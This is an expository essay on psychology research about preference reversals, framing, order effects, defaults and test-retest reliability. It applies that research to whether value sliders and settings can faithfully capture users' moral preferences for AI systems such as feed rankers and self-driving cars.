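A deeper objection is that the tasks may ask about different things. A person can consistently think that a painting is worth more than a bicycle and still prefer to have the bicycle, so a price and a choice need not agree. Lemli and Landy argue that this explanation doesn't apply to moral judgments, because it makes no sense to say that a treatment must reach a certain survival rate before its side effects are ethically acceptable and then approve of one that falls short. Their reply is convincing for these experiments. But a person who thinks that no number of lives could justify a violent killing can hardly express that in a blank that requires a number. For this person, matching and choice are not fully equivalent, and part of the gap in the table may come from people who had to give a number when they thought none was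 high enough.

The reversals are also larger than everyday moral questions would produce. Lemli and Landy ran pretests to find symptoms and survival rates that would pull people in opposite directions, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic had designed their bets. They also dropped 102 of their first 251 participants, about two in five, for judging a programme that was worse in both respects to be the more ethical one. Removing these people makes the comparison cleaner, but an AI company can't remove users from its settings page for misreading the question.

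### Equal on paper

The dilemmas above pit one consideration against a quite different one, while Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, studied how people value one group of patients against another. They asked 1,007 people in Sweden to fill in the number that would make two medical projects equally attractive, for instance how many men one project must treat to match another that treats 100 women. At least a month later, 150 of these people chose between projects they had made equal. The instructions encouraged anyone who found two projects equally attractive to toss a coin or roll a die.

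In matching, 88% of people valued women and men equally, but when they had to choose, 85% picked the project for women. Of the 135 who had valued women and men equally, 114 chose the women. The split was even larger for nationality, where 101 of the 108 people who had valued Swedish and Canadian patients equally chose the Swedes.

Lemli and Landy point out that this may not be an inconsistency. Someone who values two projects equally still has to pick one, and might always break ties in favour of women. Erlandsson and colleagues' results on age partly answer this objection. Some participants had valued children above adults, so the projects they had made equal treated fewer children than adults or gave the children a smaller benefit. Of these participants, 73% still chose the project for children. A tie-breaking rule could technically explain that too, because their matching answers had made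 the two projects equal in value. Researchers could settle the question by slightly improving one of the projects after the matching and seeing whether people switched to it.

Even if the preference for women is only tie-breaking, it matters to a designer. Most people gave a number that treated the sexes equally, so a system that stored their answers would treat women and men alike, while one that inferred weights from their choices would favour women. Neither system is obviously wrong about what a person values. The equal answer may be a principle that the person endorses on reflection but fails to follow under pressure, or it may be what people write when 100 is printed beside the blank.

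### One at a time or side by side

Ways of asking differ in how many options people see at once. In *separate evaluation* a person judges one option without seeing the other, and in *joint evaluation* the person sees both together. *Sequential evaluation* falls between these, with the person seeing one option after another.

Landy and colleagues had 305 people rate the same killings, showing each person either one kind or both side by side. People who saw only one kind rated the indirect killing that saves 5 well above the violent one that saves 100 (1.32 against 0.13). People who saw both rated the violent one slightly higher (0.59 against 0.50). The shift between the two conditions was statistically significant. But the 0.09 gap in the side-by-side ratings is tiny next to a standard deviation of almost 3, so it is safer to conclude that seeing both killings removed the preference than that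 it reversed it.

The usual explanation, which Lemli and Landy take from the psychologist Christopher Hsee, is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Anyone can react to a violent killing or a painful symptom without comparing it with anything. But it is much easier to judge whether saving 100 people is a lot, or whether an 84% survival rate is good, when there is another number to compare it with. As this explanation predicts, survival rates counted for more in Lemli and Landy's third study when people rated the cancer programmes together than when they rated them one after another.

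People's ratings of medical projects also depend on how the projects are presented. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, ran ten studies in which 9,187 people rated medical projects and allocated money to them. According to Lemli and Landy's summary, people who saw the projects one at a time rated them about the same regardless of how many patients each would help. When people saw the projects side by side, their ratings depended largely on the number of lives saved.

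Differences in how options are presented also confound some comparisons between tasks. A choice shows two options side by side, while researchers often collect ratings one at a time. Lemli and Landy suspect that this difference in layout caused the reversals that studies have found between choice and rating. A designer who switched from separate ratings to a side-by-side comparison could therefore change users' answers without changing the scale.

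### Which of these tasks a slider resembles

None of these experiments tested a settings page, so applying their results to one is an inference. A slider labelled "tradition", alone on a screen, is a case of separate evaluation. The user has nothing to compare tradition with, so the answer probably reflects how appealing the word is. The 19 sliders of the feed system are closer to sequential evaluation. A careful user can scroll back and notice that they have now rated tradition above caring, but they don't have to compare the two, and raising one slider doesn't lower the others.

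A slider that trades one value against another is closer to matching, because its position sets a rate of exchange. The passenger's knob works this way, and so do the paired weights for utilitarianism and deontology, which must add up to 1. But in matching, people see concrete options and fill in a number of lives or dollars, while a passenger sets the knob to a bare number such as 0.6, which may be harder to connect with any particular accident.

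The knob's arithmetic shows what a reversal would do. Suppose swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5 and driving on would kill a pedestrian with probability *q*. With the knob at *x*, the two courses are equally bad when

0.5*x* = (1 − *x*)*q*, so that *x* = *q*/(*q* + 0.5).

A designer could therefore set the knob with a matching question, which asks how high the pedestrian's risk must be for swerving and driving on to be equally bad. A passenger who answers 0.6 gets a setting of about 0.55. The designer could instead ask what the car should do in an accident where the pedestrian's risk is 0.9. If the same passenger says "drive on", the setting must be above 0.64, but a car set to 0.55 would swerve in that accident.

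No experiment has shown that passengers answer this way, but the contradiction is the kind one would expect from the matching studies. The passenger's own survival is plausibly the more prominent consideration, so it would count for more in a choice than in a matching question. And a passenger who starts from the 0.5 printed in the matching question and adjusts too little will end up near the impartial setting.

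In the road-safety dilemma, people favoured saving more lives when choosing than when matching, because the rival attribute was money. The reverse was true in the sacrificial dilemma, because the rival attribute was the horror of the act. Since the direction of the error depends on what each value competes with, it is hard to predict for other values, and a designer can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every slider.

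### Rating, ranking and dividing points

A form that asks about several values can have users rate each one on its own scale, rank them, or divide 100 points among them. A user might rate family 9 out of 10, nature 9 and tradition 6. A ranking would force this user to put either family or nature first, even though they rated the two equally. With 100 points to divide, the same user might give 45 each to family and nature and 10 to tradition.

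The ratings and the points put the values in the same order, so by the usual definition no reversal has occurred, but they would produce different feeds. Under the ratings, a post that scores 6 on tradition gets 6 × 6 = 36, and a post that scores 3 on family gets 3 × 9 = 27, so the tradition post comes first. Under the points, the tradition post gets 6 × 10 = 60 and the family post gets 3 × 45 = 135, so the family post comes first. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the values are, so the designer would have to decide whether first, second and third place mean weights of 3, 2 and 1 or something steeper.

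The formats also differ in whether they let people express indifference. Lemli and Landy found many more ties in rating than in matching, and their choice task didn't allow ties. They left ties out of their analysis, which is reasonable for studying preferences, but a settings page would need to store them. A user who rates every value 9 may care about all of them equally or may not have thought about how they conflict. Ranking removes the ties without showing which explanation is right, and some of the resulting order may be arbitrary.

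*The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared ratings and rankings using Americans' answers about which qualities matter most in a child, such as honesty or obedience. The two formats put the qualities in a similar order for the population as a whole, but differed on how the values relate to one another. In a ranking, moving one quality up pushes another down, so values that people could rate highly together appear to be opposed. The similar overall order should also give a designer little reassurance, because it could arise even if many individuals gave different orders in the two formats.

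Dividing points among values should work more like matching, since a point given to family can't go to another value. If so, users would have to weigh conflicts they can ignore with separate sliders, and their answers would probably differ most from their slider ratings where those conflicts are sharpest. Even the questionnaire and slider ratings in the feed study agreed only modestly, although people rated values one by one in both.

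## Whether wording, order, options and defaults move the answer

After choosing a format, such as a slider for each value, a designer still has to word the labels, order the questions, choose which options to offer and set the defaults. Premise 3 requires that these decisions don't determine the user's answer. Psychologists have studied all four, but mostly with moral dilemmas and rarely with settings pages.

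### The same deaths in different words

A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same facts differently. Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

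Saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, so the first programme has the same outcome in both versions, and so does the second. A person who prefers the certain programme in one version should prefer it in the other. But *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) recounts that 72% chose the certain programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and only 22% when they were described as deaths.

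Some researchers deny that the versions are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, at least 200 people survive in the first version and at most 200 in the second, so it would be sensible to choose the certain programme in the first and gamble in the second.

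Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, report some evidence against this. They gave 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics two problems of this kind, one worded in lives saved and the other in deaths. If the two wordings simply meant different things, the wording should have made as much difference in the second problem as in the first. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those people gave to the opposite wording. This doesn't quite refute Mandel, because seeing both versions might have made some participants realise that the numbers were exact. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also leave open that some other reading makes the answers rational.

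Their results also suggest that asking users to think harder would not help much. On the first problem, 79% of the philosophers gambled when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% when they were described as lives saved. The gap was similar for the other academics, at 83% and 43%. Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took much longer to answer, but the wording affected them just as much as it affected the rest.

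### How far wording moves people

McDonald and her colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in which researchers described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. When different people saw each version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.50 is roughly the difference between 61% and 39% approval, and 0.22 is roughly the difference between 55% and 45%.

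The original disease experiment is therefore an extreme case. Tversky and Kahneman's percentages give an odds ratio of about 9, meaning that the odds of an answer were about nine times as high under one wording as under the other. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* repeated the experiment in two online samples and found odds ratios of 4.09 and 4.66.

The average also depends heavily on one scenario. About 85% of the effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, such as one with a different catastrophe. The average was somewhat smaller when they excluded the original problem (0.46 against 0.55), but most of the remaining effects still came from modified versions of it.

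A large experiment with a different story, the trolley dilemma, found almost no effect of wording. In the dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. According to *Moral judgment reloaded*, earlier work had found that people favour acting when the question emphasises saving and favour doing nothing when it uses the word "kill". But in *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, the choices of 1,040 participants did not differ significantly between two wordings, and further tests confirmed that any effect was very small. If the researchers divided participants evenly, they had about a nine-in-ten chance of detecting a difference as small as 55% against 45%.

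A preregistered experiment described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* used five framing manipulations, one of which described the same action either as saving five swimmers or as killing a fisherman. Across the five scenarios, framing significantly affected both moral philosophers and laypeople. The trolley dilemma may resist rewording partly because everybody can see both sides of it, five deaths or one, but given these results, that can't be the whole explanation.

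### Whether people who change their answers are unreliable

Group averages don't show how many individuals would change their verdict. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to estimate this from published percentages. In one experiment, participants judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling, once to a stranger and once to a friend. Of those who judged the stranger case first, 88% considered lying to the friend worse, compared with 66% of those who judged the friend case first. Demaree-Cotton concluded that a randomly chosen participant had a 78% chance of giving the same verdict in the other order. Across the studies with significant effects, the average was 80%.

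McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups can understate how many people would change their answer. Suppose 60% approve of an act under one wording and 40% under the other. That gap would appear if 20 people in every 100 switched from yes to no, but also if 30 switched from yes to no and 10 from no to yes, in which case 40 would have changed their answer. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share of people in these studies who would keep their verdict.

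Demaree-Cotton's figure also depends on which studies it includes. Most of the studies in the table concern the order of questions, and the disease problem is left out because it asks people to choose a programme rather than give a moral verdict. By the same method, the disease problem would give a figure of 50%. Excluding it makes sense for a philosopher interested in moral beliefs, but a value setting tells a system what to do, so it is at least as close to a choice as to a belief.

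Even so, the two sides disagree more about what the data imply than about the data themselves. An effect of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points on an evenly divided question, close to Demaree-Cotton's average of 20. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, argues that when people give opposite verdicts on equivalent descriptions, at least one verdict must be wrong, and that if this happens often enough, nobody should trust such verdicts without independent support. He suggests that a 45% chance of error is clearly too high. Demaree-Cotton replies that 80% reliability is probably enough for initial trust, and that judgments about everyday moral questions should be more reliable than judgments about dilemmas designed to be hard.

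Both positions need a standard for how much error is acceptable. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that this depends on the stakes. They are replying to the philosopher Joshua May, who holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. They dispute his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if he were right. A one-in-five chance that the wording decided the answer would be far too high for the passenger's knob in a self-driving car.

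Framing might sway everyone occasionally or a few people nearly always. In the second case, asking each user twice in different words could identify the unreliable settings. Demaree-Cotton points out that the published studies could not distinguish these possibilities because most showed each person only one version. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested four types of framing effect on the same people. They conclude that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

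Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing had less effect on strongly held attitudes and on matters that concerned people personally. If the same holds for ethical values, users may be harder to sway on the ones they care about most. But the philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that they already had stable opinions on these problems were no less affected than the others. This comparison involved fewer people, though, and could have missed a modest difference.

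### One filter with two labels

Suppose a slider from 0 to 10 sets how strictly an AI system filters posts. One designer labels it "protect users from harm", and another labels it "restrict what users may see". The filter is the same under both labels. For every 1,000 posts, moving the slider from 5 to 6 removes 5 more harmful posts and 20 more harmless ones.

A user who chooses 6 over 5 is willing to lose at least 4 harmless posts to avoid one harmful post, and a user who chooses 5 over 6 is not. Someone who would choose 6 under the first label and 5 under the second therefore gives incompatible answers about the same trade-off. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but the averages for moral framing suggest what to expect. If users' answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, effects of 0.22 and 0.50 would shift the average by about 0.4 and 1 point, enough to move many users by one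 step.

However, the labels are less equivalent than the two descriptions of the disease. A reader told that 200 of 600 people survive can work out that 400 die, but a user can't tell from "protect users from harm" how many harmless posts will disappear. *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions* makes a similar criticism of standard moral dilemmas, which state that the action saves five workmen but not that doing nothing saves the stranger. A user who answers 6 and then 5 might be responding sensibly to incomplete information. A designer could check by printing both numbers beside the slider under each label. Any gap that remained would be a true framing effect, and the rest would have come from the missing information.

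Replacing a word with a near-synonym can also change people's answers. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people judged 15 short stories and were more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so people weren't necessarily being inconsistent. But a designer who picks one of them for a label because it sounds better may change the values users save.

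People may find it easier to say which considerations matter than how much they matter. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect which features of a case people judged morally relevant. A user might say under either label that both safety and openness count. But to set the slider, the user has to weigh one against the other, and that weighting can shift even when their overall verdict stays the same.

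### What came before the question

The order of questions can change answers even when the wording stays the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave their participants two versions of the trolley dilemma. In one, a person saves five people by flipping a switch. In the other, the person saves them by either pushing somebody onto the track or dropping somebody there through a trapdoor.

Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Flipping the switch averaged 3.2, on the good side of the neutral 4, when it came first, and 4.2 when it came after a push or drop, a shift of a sixth of the scale. The order also changed how many people rated pushing and switching equally, from 24% when the switch came first to 45% when it came second. Philosophers who specialised in ethics were no more consistent. The share of them who rated the switch equal to the push or drop rose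 from 26% to 56%.

Someone who has just condemned the push may try to be consistent when judging the switch, while someone who has just accepted the switch may still reject the push because it seems too different. Both responses are understandable, but they would make the user's final settings depend on which question the designer put first.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order affects judgments only of acts that people normally consider acceptable, and only when an unacceptable act comes immediately before. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of 16 comparisons of this kind, describes a similar pattern, in which later judgments become stricter but not more lenient. Its author found signs of publication bias but still thinks the effect is real. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants were slightly more lenient about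 pushing and dropping when these came second, with shifts of 0.3 and 0.5 points.

Results for abstract principles, which are closer to what a value slider measures, were less consistent. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the dilemmas changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The share was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. In the 2015 experiment it was 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could easily produce. So order may affect answers to a slider labelled "never use people as a means" less than it affects verdicts on particular cases, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on.

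### An option almost nobody wants

Adding an option to a menu can change which of the existing options people pick. In the *attraction effect*, adding a *decoy*, an option clearly worse than one of the others, makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. According to theories of rational choice, someone who prefers A to B should not switch to B when an inferior version of B is added.

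Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested this on rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B a 30% chance of saving 33, so each would save about 10 people on average. Each version of the question added a third plan. In one, it had a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which is worse than A but not clearly worse than B. In the other, it had a 25% chance of saving 33, which is worse than B but not clearly worse than A.

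The 51 students in this experiment answered both versions of each question and mostly chose the same plan both times. When they switched between A and B, 84% of the switches followed decoys like these.

Two larger experiments added other dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail and whether to pay more for boots from a company that treats its workers well. In the first, 475 people saw the two versions in separate sessions. With decoys that were worse on one feature, they switched in the predicted direction in 22% of cases and in the opposite direction in 15%. In the second, 456 people saw both versions in one sitting, and the figures were 10% and 5%. If the opposite switches show how often people change their answers at random, the decoy accounts for switches in only about 5 to 7% of cases.

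The effect also varied between dilemmas. In the boots dilemma, most switches in the first of these experiments went against the decoy, but most followed it after Hao and Lewis widened the price differences. They attribute some of this variation to people's different moral rankings. For example, paying for a sick parent's medicine is a worse reason to rob someone than paying for a sick child's only if one ranks the child first. Someone who ranks the parent first would see the supposed decoy as the better option. A designer who adds a third option to a menu of values therefore can't know which users it will act as a decoy for, or which way it will push them.

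Hao and Lewis don't regard the switches as irrational. They favour a theory in which people can judge each option's overall worth only roughly, so an easy comparison between two similar options gives them useful information. The answer a system stores still doesn't show whether the user would have chosen the same option from a different menu.

### Settings that nobody changes

The default is often the most influential part of the context, because many users never answer the question. *Do users change their settings?* (2011) describes an informal survey in which the usability researcher Jared Spool asked Microsoft Word users to send in their settings files. Fewer than 5% had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default, and some users told Spool they assumed Microsoft had a reason for this, but he later learned that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros.

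Experiments can show what people would have chosen without a default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Some were given a default, which they could change with one click. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, and when the default was to donate, 82% remained donors. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79% said yes.

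These figures give a rough estimate of how often an unchanged setting reflects what someone wants. When the default was not to donate, 58 of every 100 people left it alone, but the forced choice suggests that only about 21 in 100 wanted that answer. So at most 21 of the 58 unchanged settings, or 36%, matched what the person would have said if asked. The groups were small, and the opposite default hardly changed the result (82% chose to donate, against 79% in the forced choice), so the 36% won't apply to every setting. But it shows that an unchanged setting can be weak evidence of a value, even when it is easy to change.

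Defaults also affect decisions other than organ donation. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. On an evenly divided question, that is roughly the difference between 65% and 35% of people choosing an option. It is larger than the average effect of moral framing, even before that average is corrected for missing studies. The effect of defaults varied widely between studies.

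Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults, and each changes what an unchanged setting means. First, finding the menu and thinking about the question takes effort, and a user who hasn't done so has expressed no view. Second, like Spool's Word users, people may assume that the company chose the default for a good reason, in which case the setting reflects their trust in the company more than their own values. Third, people may see the default as something they already have. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when they looked like this or like a recommendation.

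That last result fits the third explanation, that people treat the default as a reference point and count any move away from it as a loss. Suppose losses count twice as much as equal gains, and the filter slider starts at 6. Moving to 5 would restore 20 harmless posts but let through 5 harmful ones. The user will move only if 20 harmless posts outweigh 10 harmful ones, so avoiding one harmful post must be worth fewer than 2 harmless posts to them. If the slider starts at 5, the user will move to 6 only if avoiding one harmful post is worth more than 8 harmless ones. Users who value it at between 2 and 8 harmless posts will keep whichever of the two settings the designer chose.

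## Whether the answer stays the same over time

Premise 4 requires that a user who opened the same control next week and answered afresh would give the same answer. A stored setting that stays the same for years doesn't show this, because the user may never have touched the default. Psychologists test stability by asking the same people the same questions twice. The correlation between the two sets of answers, called the *test-retest correlation*, is 1 when the second answers follow the first perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. For questions about morals and values, it is usually between 0.5 and 0.9. Whether that is high enough for a value setting depends on how far one person's answer moves.

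### From a correlation to points on a slider

Psychologists usually treat an answer as a sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

A person's *true score* is the average answer they would give if they answered the same question many times with no memory of their earlier answers. The *error* is the random part of a single answer, which might come from tiredness, a recent argument or a slip of the hand. The name "true score" is a little misleading, because the average includes any systematic shift, such as one caused by a slider's starting point.

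People's answers differ partly because their true scores differ and partly because of error. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

A test-retest correlation estimates the share of variation in answers that comes from differences in people's true scores. Each person's two answers contain the same true score but separate errors, so the two sets of answers correlate only because of the true scores. The estimate is too low if people's true scores change between the two answers, and too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it.

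The remaining variance is error. Its square root is the *standard error of measurement*, which gives the typical size of an error in the units of the scale:

standard error = SD × √(1 − *r*)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the group's answers and *r* is the reliability.

Suppose that users' answers on a slider for tradition, from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.66. The total variance is 400, of which 264 comes from true scores and 136 from error, so the standard error is about 12 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of a user's answers will fall within about 23 points of that user's own average. Someone whose average is 60 could easily set the slider to 48 one week and 70 the next.

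Comparing two settings is harder still, because both contain errors. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 11.7, or 16.5 points, so a user's two settings must differ by about 32 points to exceed the gap that noise would normally produce. A user who moves tradition from 50 to 75 may have changed their mind, but a user whose true score had stayed the same would move the slider at least that far about one time in eight.

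| Reliability | Standard error, in points | 95% of answers fall within | Two settings must differ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14.1 | ±28 | 39 |
| 0.66 | 11.7 | ±23 | 32 |
| 0.80 | 8.9 | ±18 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 6.3 | ±12 | 18 |

A standard error of 12 points is about one step on the feed sliders, whose positions are 12.5% of the scale apart. The same error is far more serious for the knob in the self-driving car. In the accident where the decision flips at 0.64, a passenger whose average answer is 0.6 would set the knob above 0.64 about 36% of the time, and the car would then drive into the pedestrian instead of swerving.

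These numbers only illustrate what a reliability of 0.66 would mean. The standard deviation of 20 is invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy.

### The same dilemmas a week later

The reliability of 0.66 comes from an experiment in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022). The researchers asked people in Britain and the United States to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for neither. They judged the same dilemmas twice more, at intervals of 6 to 8 days. The researchers changed the characters' names each time so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

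Among the 288 people in the first comparison, the correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the six dilemmas and averaged 0.66. About half of all ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Many of these changes did not change the verdict, but 8 to 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, switched between "should" and "should not". The average reversal covered 3.6 points of the scale, so these participants were rarely near the middle. Answers were somewhat steadier between the second and third rounds, which 241 people completed. The average correlation rose to 0.74, and 6 to 17% reversed their verdict.

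The reversals were spread across many participants, so a system could not solve most of the problem by finding a few erratic users and treating their settings with caution. Between the first two rounds, 46% of participants reversed none of their six verdicts, 33% reversed one, and about 21% reversed two or more. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some researchers use a single dilemma to decide whether somebody is a utilitarian. They consider it unacceptable that about one participant in seven would get one result one week and the opposite result the next. A settings page that asks one question and keeps the answer has the same weakness.

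Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to moral dilemmas like these were about as stable as agreement with general moral statements. He had expected the dilemma answers to be less stable. Dilemmas are meant to be hard, so they could have exaggerated how unstable moral answers are. The comparison matters here because general statements are closer than dilemmas to what a value slider measures.

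People might also answer more consistently in real life than in an online survey. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that measurement error could explain some of the changes, even though they excluded people who failed an attention check. This is a fair reason to think that people's moral convictions are more stable than their survey answers, but it gives little reason to trust value settings, because a user who opens a menu on the way to doing something else probably pays no more attention than a paid participant.

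### Retesting value questionnaires

Several questionnaires measure people's values more directly than dilemmas do. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items about five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents say, for instance, how strongly they agree that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. The rival Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, property and returning favours. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the basic values that the feed system's sliders were taken from. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as somebody who likes to take risks, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person.

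Rehren compiled the retests of the first two questionnaires, which came from Graham and colleagues in 2011 and Curry and colleagues in 2019. Schwartz reports retests of an older, ten-value version of his questionnaire in a chapter published by the European Social Survey (2023). *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* adds a newer scale with four dimensions.

| Measure | Who answered | Time between answers | Test-retest correlations |
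|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations (Graham and colleagues) | 123 students | 37 days on average | 0.68–0.82 |
| Moral Foundations (Curry and colleagues) | 137 adults | 1 month | 0.46–0.75 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation | the same 137 adults | 1 month | 0.66–0.87 |
| Schwartz's ten values | students in Israel | 2 weeks | 0.66–0.88 |
| Schwartz's ten values | students in Germany | 6 weeks | 0.62–0.82 |
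| Values Internalization Scale | 184 people | 5 weeks | 0.60–0.69 |
| Six dilemmas, first two rounds | 288 people | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 |

Schwartz's values were slightly more stable than the moral foundations, averaging 0.81 in Israel and 0.73 in Germany. Tradition was one of the steadier values, at 0.81 and 0.80. Benevolence (concern for people close to you) was at 0.82 over two weeks in Israel but only 0.62 over six weeks in Germany. The longer gap may explain some of that drop, but we can't tell from this comparison because the two groups also came from different countries. The Values Internalization Scale paper also cites two earlier, lower averages for Schwartz's values, 0.65 and 0.64.

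Psychologists often treat a reliability of 0.70 as adequate, and most of these figures are near or above it. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong stress that this threshold is only a convention. On the slider with a standard deviation of 20, a reliability of 0.70 still means a standard error of 11 points.

A retest correlation depends on how much the people in a group differ, as well as on how steady their answers are. The two Moral Foundations retests used the same questionnaire and similar intervals, yet the correlation for fairness was 0.68 in one and 0.46 in the other. The second group's answers may have been noisier, or its members may have been more alike. In the slider example, 264 points of variance came from true scores and 136 from error. If the users' true scores varied by only 100, the reliability would fall from 0.66 to 0.42, although each person's answers would be as steady as before.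 A designer therefore learns little from a published correlation unless the users differ about as much as the study's participants did, and would do better to use the standard error.

The share of people who change their answers seems to grow surprisingly little over longer intervals. Rehren analysed another research group's data on 127 people who had filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. On average across the statements about each of the five concerns, 10 to 15% of people switched between agreeing and disagreeing over about a year, and 13 to 20% over about two and a half years. In the dilemma experiment, an average of 14% switched over just a week.

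### Why one slider is less steady than a questionnaire

In most of these questionnaires, each score is an average of several answers, whereas a value setting is often a single answer. Averaging *k* questions divides the error variance by *k*, provided the errors are independent, and leaves the true scores alone if the questions all measure the same thing. If one question has reliability *r*, the average of *k* questions has reliability

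*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Four sliders about tradition, each with a reliability of 0.66, would together have a reliability of 0.89. The standard error of their average would be about 6 points instead of 12.

Measuring two things with different numbers of questions can make one look more stable than the other. A co-author of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire raised this objection on his website The Righteous Mind (2016) to a study that had measured each moral foundation with 2 items and political ideology with 23. He argued that ideology would look stable and the foundations unstable even if both were equally stable. The formula supports his argument. If every item had a reliability of 0.30, the 2-item scores would have a reliability of 0.46 and the 23-item score 0.91. He and his colleagues would not endorse any version of their questionnaire with fewer than 20 items, four for each foundation.

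Asking more questions improves reliability only if the questions measure the same thing. Averaging answers about unrelated opinions shrinks the real differences between people along with the errors, so reliability barely rises. Something like this may have happened in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), by Helzer and colleagues. They had people answer yes or no to five dilemmas on two occasions at least eight days apart. People's average answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.66, the same figure that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong later found for single dilemmas. If the five dilemmas had all measured one underlying attitude with a reliability of 0.66 each, the correlation between the averages should have been about 0.91. The yes-or-no format may explain some of the gap, because it records a slight leaning and a firm conviction in the same way.

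Schwartz chose his questions to cover different sides of each value, so people's answers to the questions about one value often don't agree closely. This agreement is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. For tradition, alpha was only 0.37 among Israeli students, even though tradition scores were among the steadiest in the retests. The questions about tradition evidently measure different things, and people answer each of them fairly consistently over time. The newer version of the questionnaire, which covers 19 values with three questions each, has the same problem. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, agreement was lowest for humility, with alpha below 0.50 in most age groups.

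A slider labelled "tradition" covers several things with one word. A user might think of religion one week and family customs the next, and the setting would then change even if they answered carefully and their views on both stayed the same. A more specific label might prevent some of this.

*Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* (Sandy, Gosling and colleagues, 2016) shortens a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire to 20 items and then to 10. The 10-item version has one item for each value, which makes it the closest of the questionnaires to a single slider. Among 29,143 people, both short versions were related to other characteristics in much the same way as the full questionnaire. This makes them useful for research, but it doesn't show how stable one person's answers are over time.

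Noise also affects how to read the modest correlation of 0.39 between sliders and questionnaire in the feed study, since random error in either set of answers pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the sliders and the questionnaire both had a reliability of 0.66, an underlying correlation of 0.59 between them would produce the observed 0.39. Some of the disagreement between the two may therefore be noise that would also have appeared if participants had set the same sliders twice.

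Longer forms take more time, which a company that offers sliders is presumably trying to save its users. Schwartz estimates that a 21-item version of his questionnaire takes five or six minutes. At that pace, the 57 items that measure the 19 values would take about 15 minutes.

### Who gets the kidney, ten times over

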